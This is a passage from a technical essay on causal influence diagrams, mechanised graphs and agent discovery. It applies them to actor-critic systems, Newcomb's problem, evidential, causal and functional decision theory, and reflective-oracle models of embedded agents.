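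H denotes the user's opinion after seeing a post. The mechanised graph then contains the path m(H) → m(U) → m(D), so the recommender's policy adapts to the way posts change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on those opinions. If the developers obtain their predictions in a way that doesn't depend on how people react to recommendations, the influence diagram is the same, but the mechanised graph has no arrow from m(H) to m(U) and the original conclusion still holds.

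Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. The path criterion covers arrows between object-level variables and treats each probability table as fixed. An arrow into m(U) means the utility table itself responds to something, so the system can adapt to a variable through a route the criterion doesn't cover.

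The condition is often reasonable, since moving the cheese doesn't make the ice more slippery. It is less safe to assume when developers train a reward model on human behaviour, because the behaviour they record may be a response to the system's earlier outputs.

### Two agents that act as one

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano privately raised a counterexample to incentive analysis. It concerns *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which one component chooses actions and the other predicts how much reward they will bring. For a single step, the diagram is:

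```
    A ------> S ------> R
    |                   |
    v                   v
    Y ----------------> W
    ^
    |
    Q
```

The critic produces a list, Q, with a predicted reward for each action. The actor picks an action, A, and tries to maximize that action's predicted reward, Y. The action leads to a state, S, and an actual reward, R. The critic tries to predict accurately, so its utility is W = −(R − Y)².

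An actor-critic system clearly tries to reach states with high rewards, but the diagram would not show this if a modeller drew A as a chance node, thinking that the actor merely follows the critic's advice. The critic would then be the only agent, and the only path from its decision to its utility would be Q → Y → W. By the path criterion, the system would have no incentive to influence the state or the reward.

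Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 and another to a reward of 3. The critic predicts these rewards correctly, and the actor picks the second action. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to the first. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's old predictions fixed, the actor keeps picking the second action. The predicted reward is then 3 and the actual reward is 1, so the critic's utility is −(1 − 3)² = −4.

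The mechanised graph has arrows from m(S) to m(Q) and from m(Q) to m(A), but none directly from m(S) to m(A). Since m(A) has an incoming arrow, treating A as a chance node breaks the condition for reliable incentive analysis. The procedure correctly identifies two agents, an actor with utility Y and a critic with utility W, but the path criterion covers only one.

Kenton and colleagues suggest a simpler diagram, in which a single agent chooses A, A affects the state S, and S determines the agent's utility R. Under the path criterion, the agent can then have an incentive to influence S, as expected. They don't prove that a modeller may merge the two components in this way.

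Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call a simple model a *mechanised abstraction* of a detailed one if the two models predict the same effects for every intervention that has a counterpart in both. In the example, if the experimenter swaps the actions' effects in the detailed model, lets both components adapt, and then looks only at A, S and R, the result is the same as swapping the effects in the simple model and letting a single reward maximiser adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds generally for their one-step actor-critic model, so the two components together behave as one agent that maximises R.

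Almost anything could count as an agent if its utility could be constant, since every choice would then be optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances. They also prove that a node in a simplified model cannot be a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms behind it never respond to anything. This result holds as long as the simplification can reproduce every high-level intervention and keeps different inputs to the node distinct.

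To see how far a group can resemble a single agent, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens who voted on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as one agent. The baseline was to predict that nothing would change:

| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
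| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method charges voters for the harm their votes cause others. Treating countries as agents worked well with this method and with median voting, but did worse than the baseline when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

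### What counts as an agent

The definition in *Discovering Agents* excludes some systems that people would naturally call agents. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

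Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The result is awkward for anyone assessing a system after training.

This distinction is harder to apply to language models. In Gallego's experiment, a model with fixed weights learned to avoid the whisky after reflecting on its earlier rewards. The model passes the test if the notes in its prompt count as part of its decision rule, because the rule then adapted. If the notes count as observations, the model followed the same rule throughout and only its inputs changed.

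*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the procedure because it requires someone to label variables by hand as mechanisms or object-level, and because it treats agency as all-or-nothing. The paper proposes a graded measure of how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility than by assuming it chooses at random. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19.

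This measure requires only a record of the system's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the system would adapt. A mouse with a fixed reflex to walk towards the cheese would also score 0.69, even if it would keep walking the same way on a floor that carried it away from the cheese.

#### The choice of variables

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint (B) for a thermometer (T), which may or may not give correct readings (C):

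| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | blueprint | correct reading |
| T and C | thermometer | correct reading |
| B and T | blueprint | thermometer |

None of these descriptions is wrong. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the decision appears in the next variable, because someone decided to make that kind of thermometer. If it leaves out the readings, the thermometer itself looks like the goal. The experiments' answer to a question about agency therefore depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing those variables, but no procedure.

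The procedure can also merge agents that share a goal. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it can't observe directly. The robot and the person have the same utility, so the procedure wrongly assigns their decisions to one agent.

### When the decision rule has effects of its own

The theorem also excludes agents that exploit the influence of their own decision rules. Suppose a seller decides whether to make good or poor products, and a buyer who cannot check the quality decides whether to buy. A sale is worth 3 to the seller whatever the quality. A good product is worth 2 to the buyer, and a poor one is worth −2.

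If the buyer's decision rule is fixed, quality makes no difference to the seller, who earns 3 if the buyer buys and 0 otherwise. But the buyer's rule responds to the seller's. Buyers who learn that the seller always makes poor products stay away, so a policy of making good products earns 3 and a policy of making poor ones earns 0. In the mechanised graph, with A for the seller's choice and B for the buyer's, the seller's influence follows the path

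m(A) → m(B) → B → seller's utility

This path starts at the seller's decision rule and does not pass through A. Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent optimises while treating the other agents' rules as fixed. Under that assumption, the seller is indifferent between good and poor products and never changes its rule. The procedure therefore mislabels the seller's decision and utility as chance nodes. A learning algorithm that compared whole policies by their earnings could discover the advantage of good products if buyers had time to adapt to each policy. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use this kind of influence.

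This is the procedure's most important limit for an embedded agent, whose decision rule is part of the physical world. An interviewer may read the agent's code, as in the example of the security guard, or a rival may stay away because the agent has visibly committed itself to revenge. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, has a similar structure. A mechanised graph has a node for the policy, so it can be a policy-aware model, meaning one in which other parts of the world can depend on the policy. But the theorem that identifies agents assumes that they ignore their policy's influence on the world when they choose.

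The formalism also restricts where arrows out of a decision rule can go. Each object-level variable has its own mechanism as a parent and no other mechanism. In the earlier example of an agent whose calculations made it overheat, the modeller therefore can't draw an arrow from m(D) straight to the heat, H. The modeller could draw one from m(D) to m(H), but then a mechanism other than a decision rule would have an incoming arrow, and incentive analysis would no longer be reliable.

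Representing self-modification requires an arrow from an action to a later decision rule. The discovery procedure rejects any graph with an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues draw such arrows in an appendix, for a learner whose choices and rewards in one round affect its policy in the next. They then merge the rounds into a graph without those arrows. A modeller can still represent self-modification by making the later policy an object-level variable, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues in effect do.

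Mishra and colleagues show how to calculate what an agent could gain by committing to a decision rule before the others choose. In their example, a leader has two options, one of which is better for it whatever the follower does. Choosing that option leads to an equilibrium in which the leader earns 2. If the leader instead commits openly to the worse option, the follower responds differently and the leader earns 3.

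In the graph, the commitment is an intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule and lets the follower adapt. The modeller can compare possible commitments to find the best one, but has to intervene from outside the graph because no node represents the leader's decision to commit.

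## Predictors that respond to the policy

Buyers learn a seller's policy from its past sales. A program that can read an agent's code, or run a copy of it, can respond to the agent's policy before the agent acts. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their choices, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code. When others respond to an agent's policy, a diagram with a blank decision node can favour a different choice from the one a policy-aware model favours.

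### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, and that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

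If the agent conditions on its act, it treats the choice as evidence about the prediction:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

If the agent intervenes on its act, the choice carries no information about the prediction. Let p be its probability that the opaque box is full:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is now better by $1,000, whatever p is. A causal influence diagram gives the same answer because the choice comes too late to affect the prediction, so no arrow joins the two.

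If the agent intervenes on its decision rule, the predictor responds to the new rule before filling the box:

- a rule of one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- a rule of two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, causal decision theory intervenes on the act, and functional decision theory intervenes on the rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that evidential and causal agents both fail to capture the causal structure of the problem.

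### A graph with the rule in it

A modeller who tries to draw the link between the choice and the prediction as a single causal arrow will find that neither direction works. The choice can't cause an earlier prediction, and the prediction can't cause the choice, because the agent never sees it. Something else must influence both. MacDermott and colleagues use the agent's decision rule, which they represent with a mechanism node:

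```
    m(D) -----> m(P)
     |           |
     v           v
     D           P
     |           |
     +---> U <---+
```

D is the choice, P the prediction and U the money. The arrow from m(D) to m(P) means that the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's rule. This isn't an influence diagram, because D has a probability distribution. The three theories perform different operations on the same graph:

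- evidential: E[U | D = d, observations]
- causal: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- functional: E[U | do(m(D) = rule)]

Conditioning on D gives information about m(D), and therefore about the prediction. Intervening on D removes that information because it cuts the arrow from m(D) to D. Intervening on m(D) affects the money through both the choice and the prediction.

Evidential and functional decision theory give the same figures here, but they differ in a case that Soares and Fallenstein describe. An agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The agent knows the researcher's policy.

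Once the demand arrives, paying would show that there is no scandal, so an agent that conditions on its act expects to lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. It pays, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Comparing rules gives these expected losses, in millions:

- always pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- always refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

Causal decision theory also favours refusing. The policy node therefore does more than reproduce evidential reasoning, because it distinguishes what the agent's rule causes from what its act is only evidence of.

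### When both boxes are transparent

In another version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box *on seeing that box full*. The graph gains an information link from P to D.

An agent that sees the $1,000,000 already knows what the predictor did, so its choice gives it no further evidence. Evidential and causal decision theory both favour taking the extra $1,000. But the agent's rule affected what it would see. There are four deterministic rules, with these average winnings:

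| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | $990,010 |
| take one | take one | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | $10,010 |

An evidential or causal agent that could bind itself before the prediction would choose the rule worth $990,010. A functional agent follows that rule without binding itself, even though it leaves behind $1,000 that it can see.

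MacDermott and colleagues show that to get this result, the agent has to choose a rule and also stop conditioning on what it has observed. They call a theory with both features *updateless*. A policy node alone isn't enough, because an agent that takes into account that the box is full before comparing rules will still take both boxes.

#### Predicting the decision instead of the rule

Now suppose the predictor forecasts whether the agent will one-box, not how it would respond to a full box. The prediction then depends on the decision, and the decision depends on the prediction the agent sees. The arrows D → P and P → D form a cycle, which a causal graph doesn't allow among ordinary variables.

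The story can also become contradictory. An agent could resolve to take both boxes if the opaque one is full and only one if it is empty. Every prediction about this agent would be wrong, so no predictor could be right about it 99 per cent of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that the opposite rule makes every prediction correct. Under that rule, we can't infer from the predictor's accuracy whether the box is full.

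Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by forbidding agents to follow such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead require accurate predictions to depend on the decision rule. The arrows m(D) → m(P) → P → D contain no cycle, so the modeller can combine any response by the predictor to the rule with any response by the agent to what it sees. This is a strong argument for policy nodes because it concerns whether the problem makes sense and doesn't assume that one-boxing is rational.

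### Two copies of one program

Soares and Fallenstein give an example without a predictor. Two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each knows they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. A program that intervenes on its own act treats p as fixed:

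- cooperating: 2p
- defecting: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

The program therefore defects, and so does its copy, so each gets 1 instead of 2. Its calculation includes the impossible outcome in which one program cooperates and its copy defects. The two choices are linked logically rather than causally, because the same deterministic algorithm must give the same output for the same input.

In the graph that Soares and Fallenstein propose, the single node for the algorithm has arrows to both acts. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1. They credit Spohn with reaching the same insight independently.

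#### What the shared arrow stands for

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two ways to intervene on a program's rule. A physical intervention changes one of two programs compiled from the same source code. The source code is their common cause, so changing one program does not affect its twin, and defecting is better. A logical intervention changes what the source code does wherever it runs. The graph then has an arrow from the agent's rule to its twin's, and cooperating is better.

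A programmer who edits one program after the copying should make it defect, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge, while one who writes the algorithm before the copying should make it cooperate. The disagreement is about a program that is already one of two copies, is still deciding, and cannot physically influence its twin's reasoning through its own.

Their examples of blackmail show why this distinction matters even to an agent that compares policies. In one, a researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, but the researcher would not release it against an agent whose policy is to refuse. If the researcher studies the agent's current rule, refusing is the better policy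 even in a diagram with only ordinary causal arrows.

Suppose instead that the researcher predicts from a copy of the agent's *original* code, and that the agent can modify itself only after the researcher has the copy. Nothing the agent does now can change the copy, so if the diagram's arrows represent only physical influence, the agent has no reason to adopt a policy of refusing. It has a reason to do so only if it recognises that the copy will reason as it does.

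An arrow from a shared rule expresses this dependence, but the modeler still has to decide what counts as sharing a rule. Two programs might compute the same function with different code, or agree on most inputs but not all. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) says that the agent should imagine changes only in the things that depend on the output of its decision procedure. The agent must then reason about what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. The paper describes this difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

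MacDermott and colleagues are more cautious about how an agent could learn where the arrows go. To measure the effect of an act, an experimenter can assign acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. To measure the effect of a rule, the experimenter can assign rules. But nobody has explained, even in principle, how to measure what would happen if an algorithm had a different output everywhere. In their framework, the theories give these answers:

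| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless causal decision theory has a policy node, but its arrows represent only physical causation. It differs from functional decision theory only in the final column of the table, so the argument for a policy node is separate from the argument for logical causation.

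Updateless evidential decision theory conditions on the agent's rule instead of intervening on it. It leads an agent to cooperate with its twin even if the diagram has no logical arrow, because the agent's rule is evidence about their shared source code. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, but that the two may give different answers in cases like the smoker's.

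Neal imagines such a case, in which a lesion causes cancer and also makes people adopt decision rules that lead them to smoke. Conditioning on a rule of abstaining would lower the probability of cancer, although adopting that rule wouldn't remove the lesion. Neal finds the story implausible, but not much more so than the usual version, in which the lesion makes people want to smoke.

### Spohn's common cause

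Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 onwards and later changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, he argues that even causal decision theorists should take one box. His *reflexive decision theory* adds a node for the agent's decision situation, which is the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention:

```
     B* -------> P
     |           |
     v           v
     B --------> M
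```

B is the act, P the prediction, M the money and B* the decision situation. All the arrows are ordinary causal arrows. If the predictor responds to B*, an agent that decides to one-box makes a full box likely.

Spohn then removes B* to get a model the agent can use to choose. The act and the prediction are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Normally the arrow would run from the earlier event, P, to the later one, B, but the agent would then delete it along with every other arrow into its act. Spohn therefore draws it from B to P and calls it a "shadow arrow". It represents the missing common cause and doesn't mean the act changes the past.

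The agent can now leave B without a probability, as Spohn's principle about acts requires, and still calculate expected values of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. A shadow arrow can appear in an ordinary influence diagram but not in a causal one.

#### The toxin and the smoker

Spohn thinks his argument is more convincing in a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the payment depends only on the scan. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention. But if you do decide before midnight, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, so Spohn concludes that you should decide to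 drink and then do it.

This reasoning doesn't commit Spohn to evidential decision theory. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he still advises the smoker to smoke. He would advise against it only if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking. In an earlier paper, Spohn extends the argument to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

#### Deciding before the prediction

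Spohn admits that the weak point is the timing. The person in Newcomb's problem seems to decide while standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has filled them. The philosopher Ellery Eells drew a different graph, in which some unknown earlier factor influences both the decision situation and the prediction. A person who knows her own beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes.

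Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and may discover this only by deliberating. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they hold and reach a quite different conclusion.

Neal's objection is persuasive for people but weaker for a deterministic program in a predictable environment, since the program's code already determines the outcome of any reconsideration. But for such a program, the common cause is the code, or the rule it implements, not an intention formed in advance. Spohn's argument supports including the source of the choice in the graph. However, a decision situation contains particular beliefs and desires, while a policy covers every observation the agent might make.

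### The case for taking both boxes

Causal decision theorists' standard answer to the complaint that one-boxers end up richer is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that someone facing boxes that are already full or empty can do nothing about it. Spohn accepted this answer for decades before deciding that it sounded self-pitying. Neal defends two-boxing by asking how a predictor could work.

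The predictor need not be very accurate. If it is right with probability R, conditioning on the act favours one-boxing whenever

1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

which means that R is above 0.5005. Neal describes a predictor that reaches 80 per cent by sorting people into categories. Everyone in a certain town has either Norwegian or Italian ancestors, and the two groups differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. Some of these differences may affect how people approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores.

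A person reaching for both boxes should then expect the opaque one to be empty, because people like her usually take both and the predictor knows it. But if she knew exactly how her background was connected to the prediction, she would see that leaving the $1,000 behind couldn't help her. Neal argues that since this is true of every possible connection, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know the actual connection.

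#### One prediction for everyone

To make the point clearer, Neal describes an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would one-box and otherwise leaves everyone's empty. Suppose you know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 per cent, and you consider both equally likely. If you are typical, your own choice is evidence about the majority, and conditioning on it gives:

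- one-boxing: 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000
- two-boxing: 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 201,000

But two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents. One-boxers in this case therefore can't defend their choice by saying that they end up richer.

Neal doesn't use policy nodes, but we can draw these examples with them. A shared background influences both the person's rule and the prediction, and no arrow runs from the rule to the prediction. Intervening on the rule therefore doesn't change what is in the opaque box, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more. A policy node favours one-boxing only if the predictor responds to this agent's rule, and not merely to something correlated with it.

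Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma resembles the impersonal problem, and recommends defecting. But his players are two embezzlers who know little about how the other reasons, so his argument doesn't settle what two programs should do if they know they are identical.

#### When the predictor simulates the agent

Neal argues that a predictor could be right about people 99.99 per cent of the time only by simulating their thoughts in detail. A person who knows this can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the original, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, the advantage of one-boxing is

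0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

Causal decision theory then favours one-boxing, provided that a simulated person would care about what the original receives. No policy node is necessary, because the simulated act is an ordinary cause of what goes into the box.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. The best strategy is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which earns about eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. Neal uses this gain to reject the idea that an original and its simulations must be one person making one choice.

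This approach replaces the policy node with uncertainty about which copy is choosing, but it doesn't cover every predictor. Someone who reads a two-line program that always takes both boxes can predict its choice without running it, so there is no simulated copy that the program might be. Neal recognises that a predictor could duplicate a digital agent perfectly, but leaves open whether such an agent should choose the same way a person should.

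### How far the prediction follows the rule

Sjölander separates predictors that respond to a person's way of deciding from those that rely on other clues. As in the smoking example, a node represents the person's decision theory, which Sjölander compares to MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule. An arrow leads from this node to the prediction because the person's theory might show in their eye movements, body language or brain activity. Age, sex and education can influence both the theory and the prediction.

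Sjölander then takes the position of a policy-maker who could make everyone follow the same theory, for example through education, and asks which theory would earn people the most on average. Under causal decision theory everyone would two-box, and under evidential decision theory everyone would one-box if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from evidential to causal decision theory raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. The switch gains each person $1,000 and costs $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so causal decision theory earns more if

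Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor relies entirely on age and education, Δ is zero and following causal decision theory earns $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor has been in the past. If the switch raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction from 1 to 99 per cent, Δ is 0.98 and average winnings fall from $990,000 to $11,000. A predictor's past success isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because it doesn't show what the predictor would do if people changed how they decide.

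Sjölander's model clearly supports policy-level nodes, because Δ is the effect of changing how people decide, and a graph with a node only for the act cannot represent it. But the calculation ranks theories for someone who can choose which theory people follow before the prediction. A causal decision theorist can agree that one-boxers will earn more when Δ is large and still hold that a person standing before the boxes should take both.

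## Whether a diagram can contain its own decision-maker

Sjölander's policy-maker decides which theory everyone will follow, but no node in the graph represents the policy-maker. Earlier diagrams have the same gap. Langlois and Everitt left the choice of policy open, and Kenton and colleagues had to assume from outside the graph that agents choose optimally. Whenever a modeller adds the chooser to the graph, the new graph has another chooser outside it.

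### The regress

The pattern suggests a general argument:

1. A model that recommends an option has to leave something open and compare the ways of settling it.
2. The comparison follows a selection rule, such as "take the policy with the highest expected utility" or "find an equilibrium".
3. A modeller can add a node for the selection rule. If that node has a fixed value, the model determines the choice and has nothing left to recommend. If the node is open, a further rule has to select its value.
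4. So any model that recommends something depends on a selection rule that it does not contain.

Suppose the mouse on the ice gets a node S for how it settles on a decision rule, with the possible values "maximise" and "toss a coin". Maximising leads it to go right and earn 0.70, while tossing a coin earns 0.50. If the modeller fixes S at "maximise", the graph predicts that the mouse goes right, and nothing is left to choose. If the modeller leaves S open, "maximise" is the better value, but the modeller finds this out by comparing 0.70 with 0.50. Adding a node for how the mouse chooses S would lead to the same comparison again.

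A rule that selects itself doesn't end the regress, because even an arbitrary rule can do that. Maximising selects maximising, and "take the first item on the list" selects itself if it is listed first.

#### Stopping where the answer stops changing

One reply is that the regress is harmless, because a model needs only as many levels as its question requires. The mouse should go right no matter how many levels the modeller includes. Another level matters only if it has effects that the lower levels leave out. For the overheating agent, adding the decision whether to calculate changed the best option, but adding a level above that would not have. In Newcomb's problem, the policy matters because the predictor responds to it, and a further level would matter if the predictor also studied how people adopt their policies.

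This is a good reply for a modeller who can find out what the world responds to. It still holds if another agent can read a whole program, including the part that decides when to stop deliberating, because a program is finite and a single node for its source code covers every level at once. The open choice then belongs to whoever writes the code. The reply doesn't help with the fully general procedure that Soares and Fallenstein wanted, because that procedure would have no modeller to judge where to stop.

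#### Letting training fill the top node

A trained system's policy comes from its training. A modeller can describe that process with an ordinary table of the probability of each policy, given the task and learning algorithm. The policy then becomes a chance node, and the modeller doesn't have to assume that the system chooses optimally. Such a table would be more accurate than that assumption for the warehouse robot trained by Q-learning, which keeps trying to run even though the supervisor usually stops it.

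This ends the regress for anyone who only wants to predict the robot, but the graph no longer contains a decision. If engineers use the graph to choose between Q-learning and an evolution strategy, their choice is a new decision node. A trained agent that deliberates also has to treat its options as open while it compares them. Its training may explain why it compares them as it does, but the agent can't substitute that explanation for the comparison.

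### The agent as bits on a tape

Some theories start without a fixed decision node. The most radical is Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence (2012). In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe it as a series of models that place the agent deeper and deeper inside the computation that runs its universe. The standard theory treats the agent and its environment as two programs that exchange messages, whereas in Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, one machine computes everything and the agent is a collection of bits on that machine's tape.

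To Wyeth and Hutter, this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It has no separate channels for observations and actions, so it doesn't provide a ready-made list of options. It doesn't escape the regress either. The machine's program governs what happens to every bit, so the tape contains no open choice. To find out which agent would do best, a theorist has to compare tapes that start with different bits, and that comparison happens outside all of the tapes.

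### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to the standard theory. Hutter's AIXI predicts what it will perceive if it takes certain actions, but not which actions it will take. *Joint AIXI* has a single predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, which treats both as governed by the same laws. The predictor is a weighted average of all hypotheses whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. Joint AIXI chooses by conditioning on each possible action and planning for the highest reward, which makes it a kind of evidential decision theorist.

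This planning is harder to compute than any of the predictor's hypotheses, so the process that generates the agent's actions isn't among them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what the predictor can still learn under the worst possible actions. In their simplest test world, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and the world sends the same digit back. They prove that for some endless sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next digit will match, and the probability it gives to the whole series of replies falls towards zero. Even if it gave each matching digit a probability of 0.99, it would give 1,000 matches in a row a probability of only about 0.00004. AIXI's usual predictor takes the actions as given, and its probability for the same replies never falls below a fixed positive number.

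The joint predictor's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, because some hypotheses stop producing output. If the designer rescales them to add up to 1, the predictor learns any deterministic environment of the kind the theory considers, whatever the agent does, provided the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this holds in random environments, but the question is open. They have proved that joint AIXI's predictions can fail, but they don't know whether it would ever take the actions that make them fail, so they haven't shown that it would behave badly.

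Joint AIXI assigns probabilities to its own actions, so its beliefs contain no blank node. But nothing it can consider includes the maximisation that selects those actions.

### An oracle that can describe its own users

Computer scientists sometimes study problems that no computer can solve by imagining an *oracle*, a device that returns the answers. A halting oracle can report whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, but it can't do this for programs that consult the oracle itself. Those programs require a stronger oracle, and programs that consult the stronger oracle require one stronger still, much as each selection rule needs another above it.

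In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to use only one level. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that consult that same oracle. Each question has the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", and the oracle may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* illustrates this with a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability t, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − t.

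- If 1 − t is above ½, the oracle must answer yes. Then t = 1 and 1 − t = 0, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − t is below ½, the oracle must answer no. Then t = 0 and 1 − t = 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − t is exactly ½, the oracle may toss a coin, and t = ½ is consistent.

Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that a single oracle can be consistent for all machines at once. Later work showed that a computer can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though it can't always tell when they have settled.

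Researchers could use a reflective oracle to define a version of AIXI that is itself one of the machines it considers, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. In their view, its serious limitation is that the agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves itself. The theory also does not cover an agent that might overheat.

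Reflective oracles replace an endless hierarchy with a single consistent level, so an agent's model can include a complete description of a maximising agent. But the theorist still defines the agent's policy as the best one, and the theorem guarantees that some machine in the class follows this rule.

### A universe that contains its predictor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines a joint predictor with oracles of this kind. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings. After every percept and every action of its own, the agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in.

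Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. It gives a probability of 0.45 to universes in which both players cooperate, 0.45 to those in which both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. If it conditions on cooperating, the other player cooperates with probability 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9:

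- cooperating: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- defecting: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

If the agent had instead thought that the other player would cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever the agent did, cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2. The paper proves that an agent whose initial beliefs about itself and its environment are independent acts exactly like an ordinary agent. It also proves that these beliefs are never independent under a standard prior that favours simple universes. Roughly, this is because a universe takes less code to describe if the same program appears in it twice.

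#### Setting the self-prediction aside

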